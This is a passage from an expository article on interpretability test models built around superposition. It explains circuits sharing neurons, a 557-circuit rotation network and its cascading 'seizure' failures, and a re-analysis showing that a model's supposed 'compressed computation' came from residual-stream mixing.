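2. Each neuron of a small network is represented by several neurons in the large one, and each large neuron works for many small networks.
3. To recover the output of a small neuron, the large network averages the neurons that represent it. It then writes the result back to the small network's subspace.

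The small networks can interfere with each other in two ways. Their subspaces overlap slightly, so each one reads traces of the others' variables, though a wider stream reduces this. Small networks that share a neuron can also disturb each other's outputs, but the averaging limits the effect. For example, if six neurons represent one value and another circuit adds 1 to one of them, the average changes by only 1/6.

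*Circuits in Superposition 2* (2025) showed that the calculation was wrong for networks with several layers, because the errors would grow too much from layer to layer. In its new design, neurons of the same small network never share a large neuron, and any two neurons from different small networks share at most one. A new random assignment in every layer prevents the same circuits from disturbing each other repeatedly. Inactive small networks also have to ignore weak inputs, or each would pass noise on to the next layer.

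If each layer of the large network has *D* neurons, each small network has *d* neurons per layer, and no more than *z* of them are active at once, the number that fits is roughly

*D*² / (*z*²*d*²),

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Without sharing, only *D*/*d* would fit. The square reflects the number of parameters, since a layer of the large network has *D*² weights and a layer of a small one has *d*². Merely storing features is much cheaper, as their number can grow exponentially with *D*. Adler and Shavit, in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved a related limit from the other direction. For a broad class of problems, computing *m* features takes at least on the order of √(*m* log *m*) neurons, so doubling the number of neurons allows at most about four times as many features.

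### A test with 557 circuits

*Rotations in Superposition* (2025) describes a working model of this kind, with 1,000 neurons per layer and 557 circuits of width 4. If the circuits didn't share neurons, only 250 would fit. Each circuit rotates a two-dimensional vector by its own fixed angle in each layer, but only if its on-off signal, α, is 1.

The signal is necessary because a plain rotation also rotates noise, and an inactive circuit has to ignore it. At every layer, the circuit cleans up the signal by computing

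ReLU(2α − 0.5) − ReLU(2α − 1.5).

(The post prints the two terms in the opposite order, which would give −1 for an active circuit.) A signal of 0.2 becomes 0 and a signal of 0.8 becomes 1, so errors of up to 0.25 disappear.

The builders measured how many of five rotations the circuits could perform before their errors were as large as those from guessing the average answer. With one circuit active at a time, all 557 lasted two rotations. With two active, all lasted one rotation, but at least one failed on the second. With three active, at least one failed on the first. The typical circuit lasted three rotations, or four if it was the only active one.

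The failures occur in a chain reaction that the builders call a "seizure". Noise pushes the on-off signal of an inactive circuit past 0.25, its neurons switch on, and their output adds noise to other circuits, which then switch on. The theory predicted the errors well only while they were too small to start a seizure.

In the discussion below the post, one of the builders says the network is reliable when *T*(*d*/*D*)² < 0.004, where *T* is the number of circuits. This network's limit is 250 circuits, as many as would fit without sharing. If the same formula applies to wider networks, one with 10,000 neurons per layer could hold 25,000 circuits, ten times as many as without sharing. Test models may therefore need to be much larger than most compiled ones to compute reliably in superposition.

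*Ping pong computation in superposition*, which Alex Gibson published in the same month, describes a construction that avoids noise completely, but only if one circuit is active at a time. The shared-MLP transformers also meet this condition, because the task token selects a single circuit. Such models can share neurons without the interference that limits the rotation network.

### A compiler for superposed circuits

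Bushnaq and Mendel suggested using their construction for a more sophisticated version of Tracr, which could produce a more realistic benchmark similar to InterpBench. No one appears to have built that version. The rotation network was built to check the theory and has no attention heads. No one seems to have published a test of an interpretability method on it.

The theory assumed that the weights of different circuits are unrelated, but all the circuits in the rotation network use the same on-off mechanism, so the builders had to store the average weights separately from the differences between circuits. A compiler that superposed Tracr programs would probably face the same problem, because Tracr constructs every program from a few standard parts.

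The answer key for such a model would be unusually detailed, listing every circuit, the neurons that represent each of its variables, and the expected interference. But it is unclear whether trained networks are organised this way. *Compressed Computation* (2025) notes that hand-built constructions generally rely on sparse weights, whereas its own network, trained to compare all pairs of inputs, developed dense circuits.

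Language models may also contain fewer independent circuits than the theory allows. In *Rotations in Superposition*, Bushnaq mentions very early results from splitting the parameters of GPT-2 small into independent parts. The model rarely seemed to have even as many parts as a layer has neurons. Bushnaq suggests that facts with the same answer, such as "Paris", could share one circuit. If so, a benchmark with thousands of unrelated circuits would be unrealistic in another way.

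### A hundred functions from 50 neurons

The builders of the models discussed so far know what the weights do or have at least tested it, but the builders of another well-known test model only assumed it. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun et al., 2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs and add it to that input. The network was meant to test a method that splits a network's weights into parts with separate functions.

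The obvious solution is to use one neuron for each of 50 inputs and ignore the other 50. An active input is equally likely to have any value between −1 and 1, so the average square of its ReLU is 1/6. Ignoring half of the inputs therefore gives an average error of 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network had a lower error and treated all 100 inputs similarly, so it seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons. Braun and colleagues called this "compressed computation" and suspected that it might differ from computation in superposition.

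In a re-analysis that first appeared in June 2025, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the residual stream. The network embeds its 100 inputs as random directions in a stream of 1,000 dimensions and reads them out along the same directions. These directions are not quite perpendicular, so each input returns with small traces of the others. To produce the right answer, the neurons have to compute

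ReLU(x) + Mx,

where x is the list of inputs and M is a mixing matrix that corrects for the overlaps. This looks like extra work, but it makes the task easier.

A calculation with two inputs and one neuron shows how this can happen. Exactly one input is active at a time, with a value of 1 or −1, and the other is 0. The network should output the ReLU of each input plus *m* times the other input. The neuron can read only one input, or it can read the sum of both and send the same signal to both outputs. With the best output weights for each arrangement, the average errors are:

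| | Neuron reads one input | Neuron reads both inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, no mixing (*m* = 0) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Squared error, some mixing (*m* = 0.2) | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Fourth power of the error, no mixing | 0.25 | 0.0625 |

Without mixing, sharing the neuron does not reduce the squared error. When the first input is 1, the shared neuron also sends a false signal to the second output. With mixing, the correct second output is 0.2 instead of 0, so part of the false signal becomes correct. The shared neuron's error is (1 − 2*m* + 3*m*²)/4, which falls almost linearly at first as *m* increases, then rises.

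Bhagat and colleagues found the same pattern in the full model. As the amount of mixing in training increased, the error fell almost linearly at first, then rose again at high levels. Without mixing, no network beat the obvious solution. A random symmetric mixing matrix reproduced the original results almost exactly, so nothing else about the residual stream was necessary to produce them.

Braun and colleagues had suggested that the residual stream only helped the network learn. To test this, Bhagat and colleagues trained a network with mixing, then continued training it without mixing. Its error immediately rose to at least that of the obvious solution, so the network had not learned a method that worked without mixing.

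The weights support the same explanation. The neurons' directions lie mostly in the 50-dimensional subspace that the mixing matrix amplifies most, which corresponds to its 50 largest eigenvalues. Bhagat and colleagues also constructed weights from the mixing matrix alone, without training. These beat the obvious solution but performed worse than the trained weights, and the researchers have not fully worked out how the trained network operates.

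### Checking the answer key

The model did achieve low error, but not for the reason given. A method that described the neurons as following the mixing matrix would have been more accurate than the assumed answer key, but a researcher who trusted the key would have rejected the method.

Other test models carry a similar risk wherever their builders infer the internal structure from the task. An MLP trained to carry several circuits may not have polysemantic neurons, and a compiled model squeezed into fewer dimensions may not use superposition. Bhagat and colleagues' approach suggests comparing the model with the best solution that lacks the supposed property, and removing other possible causes of the model's success to see whether its advantage remains.

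*Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) describes a repaired version of the model, which has no residual connection, and therefore no mixing, and is trained on the fourth power of the error instead of the square. The fourth power penalises large errors more heavily, so it favours many small errors over a few large ones. With the fourth power, the shared neuron's error in the two-input example is a quarter of the other arrangement's.

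The new network handles all 100 inputs about equally well. Its builders examined the weights and found that each input activates its own combination of five to seven neurons, a code that the output weights roughly reverse. They then replaced the learned combinations with ones designed by hand and described all the weights with three numbers. The error of these networks was only about 1.1 to 1.2 times that of the trained one. The learned code resembles the random subsets of Hänni and colleagues, so gradient descent can find something close to a hand-built construction.

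The builders plan to use this network to test interpretability methods, with an answer key they worked out from the trained weights and then checked. But the network has only one layer of neurons, and in the calculations of *Circuits in Superposition 2*, the largest errors appear only from the second layer onwards. The accumulating noise that made the rotation circuits fail therefore does not arise in this network.
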